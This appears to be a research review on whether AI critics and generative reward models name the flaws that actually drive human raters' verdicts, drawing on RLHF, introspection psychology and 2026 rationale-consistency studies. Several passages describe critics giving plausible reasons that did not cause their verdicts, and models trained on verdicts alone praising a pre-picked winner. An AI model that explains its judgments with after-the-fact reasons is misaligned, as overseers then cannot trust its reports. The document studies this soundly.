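# Do Model-Written Critiques Identify the Flaws That Drive Human Judgments?

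## Critiques, verdicts and what faithfulness means

A critique names one or more flaws in a piece of work, such as a wrong figure in a summary, a bug in a program, or a gap in a proof. Language models now write critiques, and a model that does so is called a critic. People read critiques while grading other models' output, models use them to revise their own answers, and some automatic graders write one before giving a mark. These uses all assume that the critic identifies the flaws that matter. A flaw can matter because it makes the work bad or because it makes people judge the work bad, and these may be different flaws.

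### How human verdicts train a model

After its first training, on large amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, they train the model on questions paired with good answers. Next, they collect verdicts from raters, the people who judge answers, and use those verdicts to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

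A verdict can be a score, a label such as "acceptable", or a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Choices are the most common. Raters often mark how strong their preference is, but training usually keeps only the winner. In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y is

P(X beats Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

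Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that raters chose are the likely winners.

This procedure doesn't record why an answer won. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, point out that a person may spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. Developers now also use verdicts from AI, and Lambert describes the exact mix of human and AI verdicts behind the latest models as unknown.

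### What critics are for

OpenAI argued in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people have trouble judging very difficult work because they cannot reliably catch all the bugs in a large program or all the false statements in a long text. A model that learns from their verdicts may then learn to give answers that look good but contain errors the raters keep missing. A model that writes critiques could point out those errors. This helps only if checking a flaw is easier than finding it, a key assumption for Saunders and colleagues, who did the research behind OpenAI's announcement. Their example is a software bug, which is easier to confirm than to discover.

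A critique also carries more information than a score. A writer, human or machine, can act on "the figure in the second line is wrong" but not on a mark of four out of seven. Readers can also check a critique against the work.

The critic that Saunders and colleagues built takes a question and an answer and must describe a flaw in the answer, even when the answer is perfect. Any critic with this requirement will sometimes have nothing true or important to report. One score therefore estimates whether the answer has any flaw, and so whether to ask for a critique, while a separate score estimates whether the resulting critique is good.

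A generative reward model reads a question and two answers, writes a critique comparing them, and then picks the better one. Researchers often use the name "LLM judge" for a general-purpose model that does the same on instruction. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts generative reward models with scalar ones, which output only a number. Training commonly rewards the generative model when its pick agrees with the human label. But guessing between two answers succeeds half the time, and Li and colleagues warn that training then reinforces any unreliable critique that happened to come before a correct pick.

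Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe this as predicting the right label for the wrong reasons. They address it by comparing the reasons a model lists with the reasons the rater wrote down. The rater's written reasons may not have caused the verdict, though, since people can misreport why they judged as they did.

### A summary with three flaws

The following example is invented. A leaflet for a medicine gives the dose as one tablet a day and warns against alcohol. A model has to summarise the leaflet for a patient in at most 100 words. Its summary gives the dose as two tablets a day, runs to 130 words and has one clumsy sentence. The alcohol warning is there, and correct. A rater counts the words, marks the summary down for its length and never notices the dose. Four critiques of the summary are available:

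| Critique | Flaw it names | Is the flaw there? | How much it matters to the patient | Did it lower this rater's mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The dose is double the correct one | Yes | Critically | No |
| B | The text is over the word limit | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
| C | One sentence is clumsy | Yes | Hardly at all | No |
| D | The alcohol warning is missing | No | Seriously, if it were true | No |

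A critique is valid if the work has the flaw it names. A, B and C are valid, but D names an invented flaw, often called a hallucinated one. Saunders and colleagues use "helpful" for roughly this property, so a high rate of helpful critiques in their work mainly shows that many of the critiques are valid.

Severity is how much a flaw matters given what the work is for. Saunders and colleagues had people grade it as minor, medium, major or critical. Each level was intended to be about twice as severe as the one before, so a critical flaw would be about eight times as severe as a minor one. C is a nitpick, which is a valid criticism too small to affect the verdict.

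From here on, helpfulness means how much a critique improves a later result, such as a revision of the work or a rater's accuracy. It depends on who reads the critique and what they do next. Many studies instead collect raters' opinions on whether a critique seemed useful, which is easier.

A critique's persuasiveness is how much reading it changes a rater's verdict, whether or not the critique is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly calls an explanation persuasive if it convinces people of a model's prediction, even if the prediction is wrong or the explanation unfaithful.

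Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A critique can be faithful to the rater or to the critic, since each may reach a verdict. It is faithful to the rater to the extent that it names the flaws that drove a verdict the human rater reached without reading it, and faithful to the critic to the extent that it names what caused the critic's own verdict. The rater must not have read the critique because a rater who reads A first may well mark the summary down for the dose, and A would then match a verdict it had helped to produce.

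### Finding the flaw that drove the verdict

A driving flaw is one whose repair would change the rater's verdict. Correct the dose in the leaflet summary and leave all 130 words in place, and this rater still marks it down. Cut it to 100 words and leave the wrong dose, and the rater is content. So the length drove the verdict. (The cut has to leave the clumsy sentence alone, or the test no longer isolates the length.)

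The test works poorly when several flaws would each have been enough for the verdict. Suppose a more careful rater notices the faults in both the dose and the length, and rejects any summary with either one. Repairing only one fault wouldn't change this rater's verdict, so under the definition the verdict has no driving flaw.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines the same problem for refusals under explicit rules. In its example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. An explanation that cites only the assets is true, but if the family fixes that problem and reapplies, it will be refused again. Changing the facts that an explanation cites can reverse the decision only if those facts include something from every independent reason for refusal. Extending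 this to critiques would naturally mean looking for the smallest set of flaws that changes the verdict when they are all fixed. For the careful rater, that set is the dose and the length together, so a critique that names only one of them is partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue on other grounds that faithfulness should be a matter of degree.

When raters choose between two answers, the repair test can also count flaws that did not decide the choice. Suppose two summaries both double the dose, and one is also too long. A rater who notices all of this will pick the shorter one. But correcting the dose in the longer summary would probably have made it win, so the test counts the dose error as a driving flaw too, even though both summaries contained it.

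### Why one property does not guarantee another

Validity does not bring severity with it, as C shows, and an alleged flaw can be grave and untrue, as D shows. A is both valid and severe and still unfaithful to this rater. Faithfulness to a rater does not require validity either. Suppose a different rater skims past the alcohol warning, believes it is missing and marks the summary down for that. D would then be the faithful critique, and it would still be false. (The "repair" in that case is to move the warning to where the rater will see it.)

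A critique's validity doesn't determine whether it helps the rater. B is valid but gives this rater nothing new. D is false, but it might lead the rater to check the leaflet for the alcohol warning and notice the dose there. Persuasiveness depends heavily on wording and placement. A confidently worded D could lower the mark further, while a hesitant A buried in a long list might persuade nobody.

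A critique can also fail to reflect the reasons for the critic's own verdict. Suppose a critic habitually gives long texts low marks, gives this summary a low mark, and then writes A. If correcting the dose would not change the mark, A is unfaithful to the critic, however valuable it is to the patient. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use the term "rationalization bias" for the systematic production of explanations that persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision. Conversely, if a critic overlooked the alcohol warning and marked the summary down because it seemed to be missing, D would faithfully report the critic's reason.

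Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue that showing a critique helps people does not show that it is faithful to the critic. An explanation system highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is correct and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

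### The most useful critique and the most faithful one

The difference between A and B fits philosophers' distinction between normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as one that favours an action, and a motivating reason as one for which somebody acts. A corrupt finance minister might introduce a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may still be justified because it will reduce child obesity, but that was not her reason. The rater in the leaflet example is not corrupt, and marked the summary down for a fair reason, which was that it broke the word limit. But the strongest reason to mark it down was the doubled dose.

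A is therefore the most useful of the four critiques, and B is the most faithful to this rater. This conflict comes from the rater's oversight, so a more capable critic would not remove it. A critic could name both flaws, and for many purposes it should, but the list would not show which flaw led to the verdict. A critic also has to favour one flaw if it has room for only one point, or if its training rewards it for matching the rater's reasons.

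A is the better critique if the aim is to correct the rater. A model that revises the summary in response to B alone will trim it to 100 words, the rater will approve it, and the patient will receive a summary that gives double the correct dose.

If the aim is to explain or predict the rater's verdicts, A is misleading. Consider two new summaries, one of 130 words with the correct dose and one of 95 words with the doubled dose. Someone relying on A would expect the long one to pass and the short one to fail, and would be wrong both times. B predicts both verdicts correctly. A developer who wants to know what a reward model has learned from these verdicts needs B, and so does a writer who wants to know why the work lost marks. Comparing B with A also shows that the rater is not checking doses.

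Developers want a generative reward model to agree with people and also to catch what people miss, and these goals can conflict. Under the comparison that Wang and colleagues propose, a model that marked the summary down and wrote A would get no credit for its reasons if the rater had written down only the length. That comparison makes sense when raters have noticed the important flaws, but otherwise it rewards a model for repeating their oversight.

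The conflict is weaker in matters of taste. If two people disagree about the tone of a poem, there may be no error that either has missed. In that case, the flaws that drive a person's verdict are nearly the same as the flaws that matter to that person. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a strong critic could be especially useful for such tasks, because people could rank the criticisms they care about without finding them all themselves, and developers could adapt a model to each person's preferences.

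## What drives a human judgment, and how well people can report it

"The reason" for a verdict can mean at least three things. A stated reason is what the rater gives when asked. A predictive reason is a feature of the work that tends to go with low marks across many verdicts. A causal reason is something that, if changed, would change the verdict, and the flaws that drive a low mark are causal reasons.

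All three can differ for a single verdict. The rater who marked down the leaflet summary for its length might explain that it was "hard to follow". An analyst with several hundred of this rater's verdicts might notice that summaries with many commas get low marks. This happens because long summaries contain more commas, and only cutting the text to 100 words would raise the mark. Developers usually have the verdicts and sometimes the stated reasons, but they need a new experiment to learn what a repair would have done.

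### How people misreport their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against taking people's stated reasons at face value. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop chose which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

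Another of their experiments resembles the repair test. It used a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of the 152 students read the whole passage, while others read a version that left out the description of the baby's messy crib, the description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, with averages less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said the description had increased the impact.

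People can also mistake an effect of their judgment for its cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. In one version the teacher was warm, and in the other he was cold and intolerant. Students who saw the cold version liked him less, and most of them found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that his accent had made them dislike him, when they found it irritating because they disliked him.

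Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have influenced them, rather than by remembering what did. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each detail had influenced each judgment. Their reports about intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the measured effects. The correlations for likeability, sympathy and flexibility were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so those reports were nearly useless. A second group, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect a judgment. Their estimates closely matched the readers' reports on all four qualities, including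 the three on which the reports were wrong.

A language model that writes critiques is in much the same position as that second group. Its training text is full of conventional explanations of why a piece of work is good or bad, so it can produce the explanation a rater would give without any access to what drove the rater's judgment. This makes it harder to test critiques by comparing them with the reasons raters state.

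These experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Participants who named a different cause may have been right about that cause, since the one the experimenters varied need not have been the only one. The shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Philosophers still dispute what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection are mistaken about what it is supposed to give access to.

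Nisbett and Wilson mostly compared groups, which cannot show that a particular person's explanation is false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they reported detecting in a later interview were included.

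Participants explained swapped faces with as much detail, emotion and confidence as faces they had actually chosen. Some cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature cannot have caused the choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original choice, as when a participant mentioned a woman's smile although the woman in the photograph now in hand looked solemn. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect, called choice blindness, with jam and tea, where people detected at most a third of the swaps.

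Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in a choice, but not that they usually do. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a radical reading of their results, because true and false explanations looked so alike. However, choosing between two faces leaves a person with little to remember about why they chose, and a rater who has just counted the words in a summary is better able to report the reason for a judgment.

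### When stated reasons are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the cause of a judgment accurately when it is easy to recall and plausible, and when few other plausible explanations are available. For example, someone who is hit by a stranger can later say, correctly, that this is why they dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson expected accuracy to fall over time, as people forget what was in front of them and use stock explanations instead. They also cited research in which clinical psychologists' and stockbrokers' accounts of how they weigh evidence at least partly matched the weights that statisticians inferred from their decisions. They attributed this to training in explicit rules, which these professionals can recite without any insight into a particular decision.

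Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave verbal reports more credit than Nisbett and Wilson did. Ericsson and Simon defended reports of what a person is attending to at the time, as when someone thinks aloud while solving a problem. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats this dispute as typical of the polarised debate about introspection.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options that varied on several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's method from the choices and compared it with the description. Morris presents the results as evidence that people can introspect on such choices, contrary to the classic view. The results may conflict less with the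 older experiments than they appear to, because attributes such as rent and size are the kind of plausible, visible causes that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report well.

This suggests that some of the reasons raters give deserve more trust than others. A rater who says an answer was "over the word limit" is citing an explicit rule they have just applied, so the reason is probably accurate. A rater is much less likely to report that an answer won because it came second or because its tone was confident. Nisbett and Wilson thought people were particularly unlikely to notice the effects of order and position, because these seem absurd as reasons for liking anything.

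### Errors that raters underweight or miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied what drove raters' scores without relying on their own explanations. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten types of error. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a lasso regression, which estimates how far the score falls when each type of error is present and drops the types that add little to the prediction.

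Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, and so did inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresents information in the request (as the leaflet summary does by doubling the dose). Four of the ten error types got no weight, but these were also the rarest, so the result is weak evidence about how raters would treat, for example, a harmful answer.

Hosking and colleagues also found problems with the error labels. As an attention check, they included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't make an answer less true or coherent. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then see errors that fit it, much as the students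 did with the teacher's accent. If so, some of the errors a rater lists result from the rater's overall judgment.

Asking people about errors also affected their verdicts. Crowdworkers who went through a checklist of errors before scoring an answer gave scores that tracked the errors more closely than people who never saw the checklist. A developer who asks for reasons along with verdicts may therefore change the verdicts.

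In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers. The researchers estimated the true error rates by carefully checking a sample of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, careful check | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, careful check |
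|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The careful check found about eleven times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did in assertive answers, but less than twice as many in cautious ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the check covered only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five writing instructions, and the people who did it had designed the experiment. The models are also long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the effect of tone depends on the readers, and there is no obvious reason for it to disappear as models improve.

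A critic that learned to name only these raters' driving flaws would therefore tend to overlook false statements made with confidence.

### What large datasets of preferences reveal

Hosking and colleagues had to choose their ten error types in advance. Newer methods start from the preferences and search for whatever predicts them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) turns a set of human choices into written principles that could explain them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for consistent differences between the two answers in each comparison.

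The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly present and describes that feature, for example as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length is held constant.

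Movva and colleagues applied this to seven widely used datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features scored 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for a reward model they trained on the same data. So a handful of describable differences per comparison is enough to achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

Raters across the datasets liked direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some were reversed in another. On LMArena, a public site where users compare models, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because users preferred the unsafe alternative. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the predicted chance of winning by 14 points. Users of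 LMArena and Reddit liked flippant jokes, but raters in HH-RLHF disliked them. A critic that learned from one of these groups would therefore criticize answers for qualities that another group likes.

Unlike the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, this method provides almost no information about factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method also depends on differences between the two answers. If both summaries of a leaflet give twice the correct dose, the rater's choice between them cannot show whether the rater cares about doses.

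Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active in each pair of answers. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Raters' stated reasons therefore match the features that predict their choices much more often than chance, but in about four cases out of ten, no active feature matched the rater's reason.

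Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people's stated reasons help predict their choices better than their other choices alone. About 900 people made 20 choices each, half of them between actions in moral dilemmas and half between films. After each choice, some participants could correct three preferences that a model had inferred from it and put into words. For the moral dilemmas, having participants keep or delete the inferences made predictions of their other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate. This did not improve predictions for films, yet participants clearly preferred the profiles that included their corrections. More detailed corrections, on a five-level scale, improved predictions for both. People's accounts of their preferences can therefore help predict their choices, but their approval of an account is poor evidence that it will.

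### Why prediction does not establish cause

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown has smaller classes and also comes earlier in the alphabet. A person can guess that class size mattered, but a standard preference model treats every difference it represents as an equally plausible contributor. Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Raters probably objected to the answers' irrelevance rather than to sustainability itself. Three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and a look at the examples suggested that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked.

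Length is the most familiar example. Raters in many datasets prefer longer answers, and Hosking and colleagues found this too, until the answers became repetitive. Suppose the longer answer wins 70 of 100 comparisons. In 60 of these, the longer answer includes an important warning that the shorter one omits, and it wins 50 times. In the other 40, the two answers have the same content, and the longer one wins 20 times, which is no better than chance. Length predicts the verdicts well, but the raters care about the warning. The critique "too short" would fit most of the losing answers, but padding them would not help them win.

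Holding length constant, as Movva and colleagues do, prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it occurs in longer answers, but it can also hide part of a real effect. Adding a missing warning makes an answer longer, so a comparison at equal length is between the answer with the warning and one that uses the same space for something else. A writer deciding whether to add the warning is instead comparing the same answer with and without it. No adjustment of this kind accounts for differences that nobody measured, and Movva and colleagues say that their features may not cause the preferences they predict.

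They add that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the human judgments. A reward model trained on the invented dataset could well learn to favour length, and a developer who wants to anticipate this needs to know that length predicts the judgments, even if it never influenced a rater.

The direct way to find out what caused a judgment is to change one thing and ask for a new verdict, as in the edit-and-rejudge tests described in the section on measuring faithfulness. But it is hard to change only one thing. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write cautiously, the answers also became shorter, and the share that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%.

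### Raters who disagree

Developers usually pool verdicts from many people, who may be reacting to different things. The sharpest division Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment was over layout. Most raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A bulleted list can therefore be a driving flaw for some raters even though it is a reason for most to choose the answer.

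Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* that such differences persist, which suggests they are not just noise. They studied four people who had each labelled the same pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each label. Agreement between any two of them was moderate, at 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify which of the four had written a label and explanation, after removing much of the influence of the sentences themselves. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 explanations by the same person.

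People therefore have stable habits in how they label and explain, though a single explanation gives only weak evidence of them. This doesn't show that their reasons are stable and differ from person to person, because the habits include how much someone writes and how often they use words such as "might". The study's main analysis also covered only four people, and their explanations are stated reasons, which may not be what drove their labels.

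Some disagreements, like the one over bulleted lists, are matters of taste. Others arise because one rater notices an error that another misses. Hosking and colleagues found that raters agreed least on factual errors and most on refusals, and they attribute this partly to the effort of checking facts. A critic that adapts to each rater's past verdicts would reflect differences in taste, but it would also overlook the kinds of errors that the rater tends to miss.

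Pooling raters' verdicts can leave no clear driving flaw. Suppose three raters reject the leaflet summary, one for the dose, one for the length and one for the clumsy sentence. A single flaw drives each rater's verdict, but repairing it would leave the other two raters still rejecting the summary, so no single flaw drives the majority verdict. Repairing any two flaws would reverse the majority verdict, so each of the three possible pairs explains it equally well.

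## How often critiques match the reasons people give

Finding out what drove a verdict takes an experiment, but many raters have already written down why they preferred an answer. In 2026, several research groups tested models' critiques by counting how many of the raters' stated reasons also appeared in them. People often misreport their reasons, so a match does not show that the critique identified what decided the verdict.

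### Splitting explanations into single reasons

Wang and colleagues took their explanations from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compare two answers to a prompt and explain their reasoning. They sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks. They then instructed OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite the experts' comments on each comparison as a list of separate points, keep only specific problems the experts had raised, merge duplicates, and drop anything vague or contradictory. They kept comparisons that had three to seven points, with an average of 4.37. They checked 93 lists by hand and found that the lists reflected the original comments.

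In one of these comparisons, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, and that Howe may have said he was "mesmerized" by her. GPT-5 reduced three raters' comments to three points: the claim about Howe has no source, the answer never directly denies the hypnosis, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. One rater had also called the second answer "less subjective", but GPT-5 dropped this comment as too subjective.

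The model under test reads the prompt and both answers, lists its reasons from most to least important, and then gives a verdict. Wang and colleagues limited every model to five reasons in their tests. Another language model, the evaluator, compares this list with the human list and scores how fully each human reason appears in the model's list, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if a model's reason makes the same specific point, and 0 if it contradicts the human reason or only says that one answer is more accurate without saying where.

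Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, and each human reason only one of the model's. Without this rule, a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" could count as a match for several specific ones. The matching that gives the highest total counts. If comparison k has n_k human reasons, and the best matching gives a total score of S_k, then over N comparisons

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / n_k).

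The score is the average share of the human raters' reasons that appear in the model's list. The list is limited to five reasons, so a perfect score is sometimes impossible. If the raters gave seven reasons, the model can match at most five, for a score of 0.71.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with a user's request for "powerful ads" for something called Tips. The ads had to include the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A has four slogans with hashtags. Answer B has three labelled options, described in the heading as under 100 characters. The human verdict favoured B, as did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The table shows which of the four human reasons each model also gave.

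| Human reason | Answer it counts against | Given by o3-mini? | Given by o3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | A | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit an ad | A | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters | A | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | B | No | Yes |

o3-mini scores 0 out of 4 and o3 scores 3 out of 4. o3-mini's reasons were that B states the character limit, uses emoji and labels its options clearly. It criticized A for not mentioning the limit but did not check whether A kept to it.

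Across the whole dataset, the two models again picked the human favourite about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Similarly, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave about as many correct verdicts as the larger Gemini 3 Pro but had clearly lower rationale consistency. Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best scored only around 0.4, so their lists contained about two in every five human reasons.

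Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its real aims from its developers, and nothing in these results suggests concealment.

The researchers also checked whether the scores depend on how they are measured. Replacing the main evaluator, a Qwen model from Alibaba, with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit). But both evaluators are language models, so this does not establish that people would match the reasons in the same way. For a second check, new annotators compared pieces of creative writing. The ranking of models was similar to the one on HelpSteer3, with a correlation of 0.85, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

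A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one rater's reasons would match another's, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. Each list of reasons in HelpSteer3 can combine comments from several raters. In the Thatcher example, one of the three raters objected only to the unsupported claim about Howe, so a critique that reproduced this rater's reasoning perfectly would match one reason out of three.

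### Training on verdicts and on reasons

Wang and colleagues then used the human reasons to train generative reward models. The model writes eight judgments for each pair of answers, and training makes it more likely to write judgments like those that receive above-average rewards for the group. If the reward depends only on the verdict, eight judgments that all pick the right answer get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the differences between their reasons.

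The combined reward multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not. The second, called average precision, measures how well the model's reasons match the human reasons, and is higher when the matching ones come first. For each matching reason, the calculation finds the share of the model's reasons, up to and including that one, that match. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons, and the first, second and fourth of the model's five reasons match, average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or about 0.36.

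Because the two numbers are multiplied, the model is rewarded only if its verdict is right and at least one of its reasons matches. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted the reasons it listed.

Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.21, while training with the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The two versions received almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked only verdicts would not have noticed the difference in consistency.

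The improvement mostly did not carry over to creative writing, where consistency started at 0.24. It fell to 0.17 after training on verdicts alone and reached only 0.25 with the combined reward. Rewarding reasons therefore prevented the decline but barely raised consistency. Much of what the model learned may be specific to the kinds of reasons that HelpSteer3's raters write.

Training also changed how often the models' reasons had certain faults. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label each reason for common faults, including one-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other. This fault appeared in 18% of reasons before training, 62% after training on verdicts alone, and 0.05% after training with the combined reward. Reasons that cited only style and reasons too vague to check also became more common after training on verdicts alone.

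Wang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on verdicts alone often picks a winner first and then praises it. But part of the change may be in how the critiques are phrased. GPT-5 was told to keep only problems when it split up the human explanations, so a model trained with the combined reward learns to write about problems. "A lists every required section" and "B leaves out a required section" can reflect the same observation, but the second is more likely to match a human reason.

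Some of the change is in the substance of the critiques as well as their wording. In one comparison, a programmer asks how to stop a Python code conversion tool from adding certain import lines, and the first answer recommends the wrong option. The original model and the version trained on verdicts alone both praised the answer for choosing the right option. The version trained with the combined reward correctly noted that the option does not do what the answer claims.

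Rewarding models for their reasons also improved their verdicts. On JudgeBench, a collection of difficult comparisons, the larger of two models scored 82.0% when trained with the combined reward and 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues also used each version as a reward model to train another model. Training with the combined-reward version produced better creative writing, with a score of 69 rather than 62 on a standard test. Human reasons are therefore useful for training, but they could be useful even if they hadn't driven the raters' verdicts.

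### What rationale consistency leaves out

Rationale consistency measures recall, the share of human reasons that a model finds, but not precision, the share of the model's own reasons that are any good. A model that matches three human reasons and adds two nitpicks gets the same score as one that matches three and adds two invented flaws. The tests restrict this padding by allowing at most five reasons, but Wang and colleagues removed the limit for training. Average precision penalises a bad reason only if it comes before a good one.

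As with the leaflet summary, a critic gets no credit for naming a serious error that the raters overlooked. In the tests, naming such an error also uses up one of the critic's five places.

Every human reason on a list counts equally. In the advertising example, the hashtags count as much as the missing product name, although an ad that never names the product is close to useless. Average precision does not correct this, because it depends on the order of the model's reasons and does not reflect which human reasons mattered most.

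Two of the reasons in that example also have the same cause, the hashtags. Three of the four ads in A are longer than 100 characters with their hashtags, but all four fit without them, so deleting the hashtags would fix both the second and third flaws in the table. The limit is ambiguous, because the user never said whether it was in characters or words.

The fourth reason in the table, that B doesn't mention playing in advance, cannot explain why B won, because it counts against B. Yet o3 gets a third of its credit for mentioning it. Another of Wang and colleagues' examples, about the plot of a television series, has the same problem. All three raters favoured the first answer, but one of the four listed reasons is that this answer includes irrelevant information. Such reasons belong in a full critique of both answers, but counting them makes the score a poorer measure of whether a model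 can identify why one answer won.

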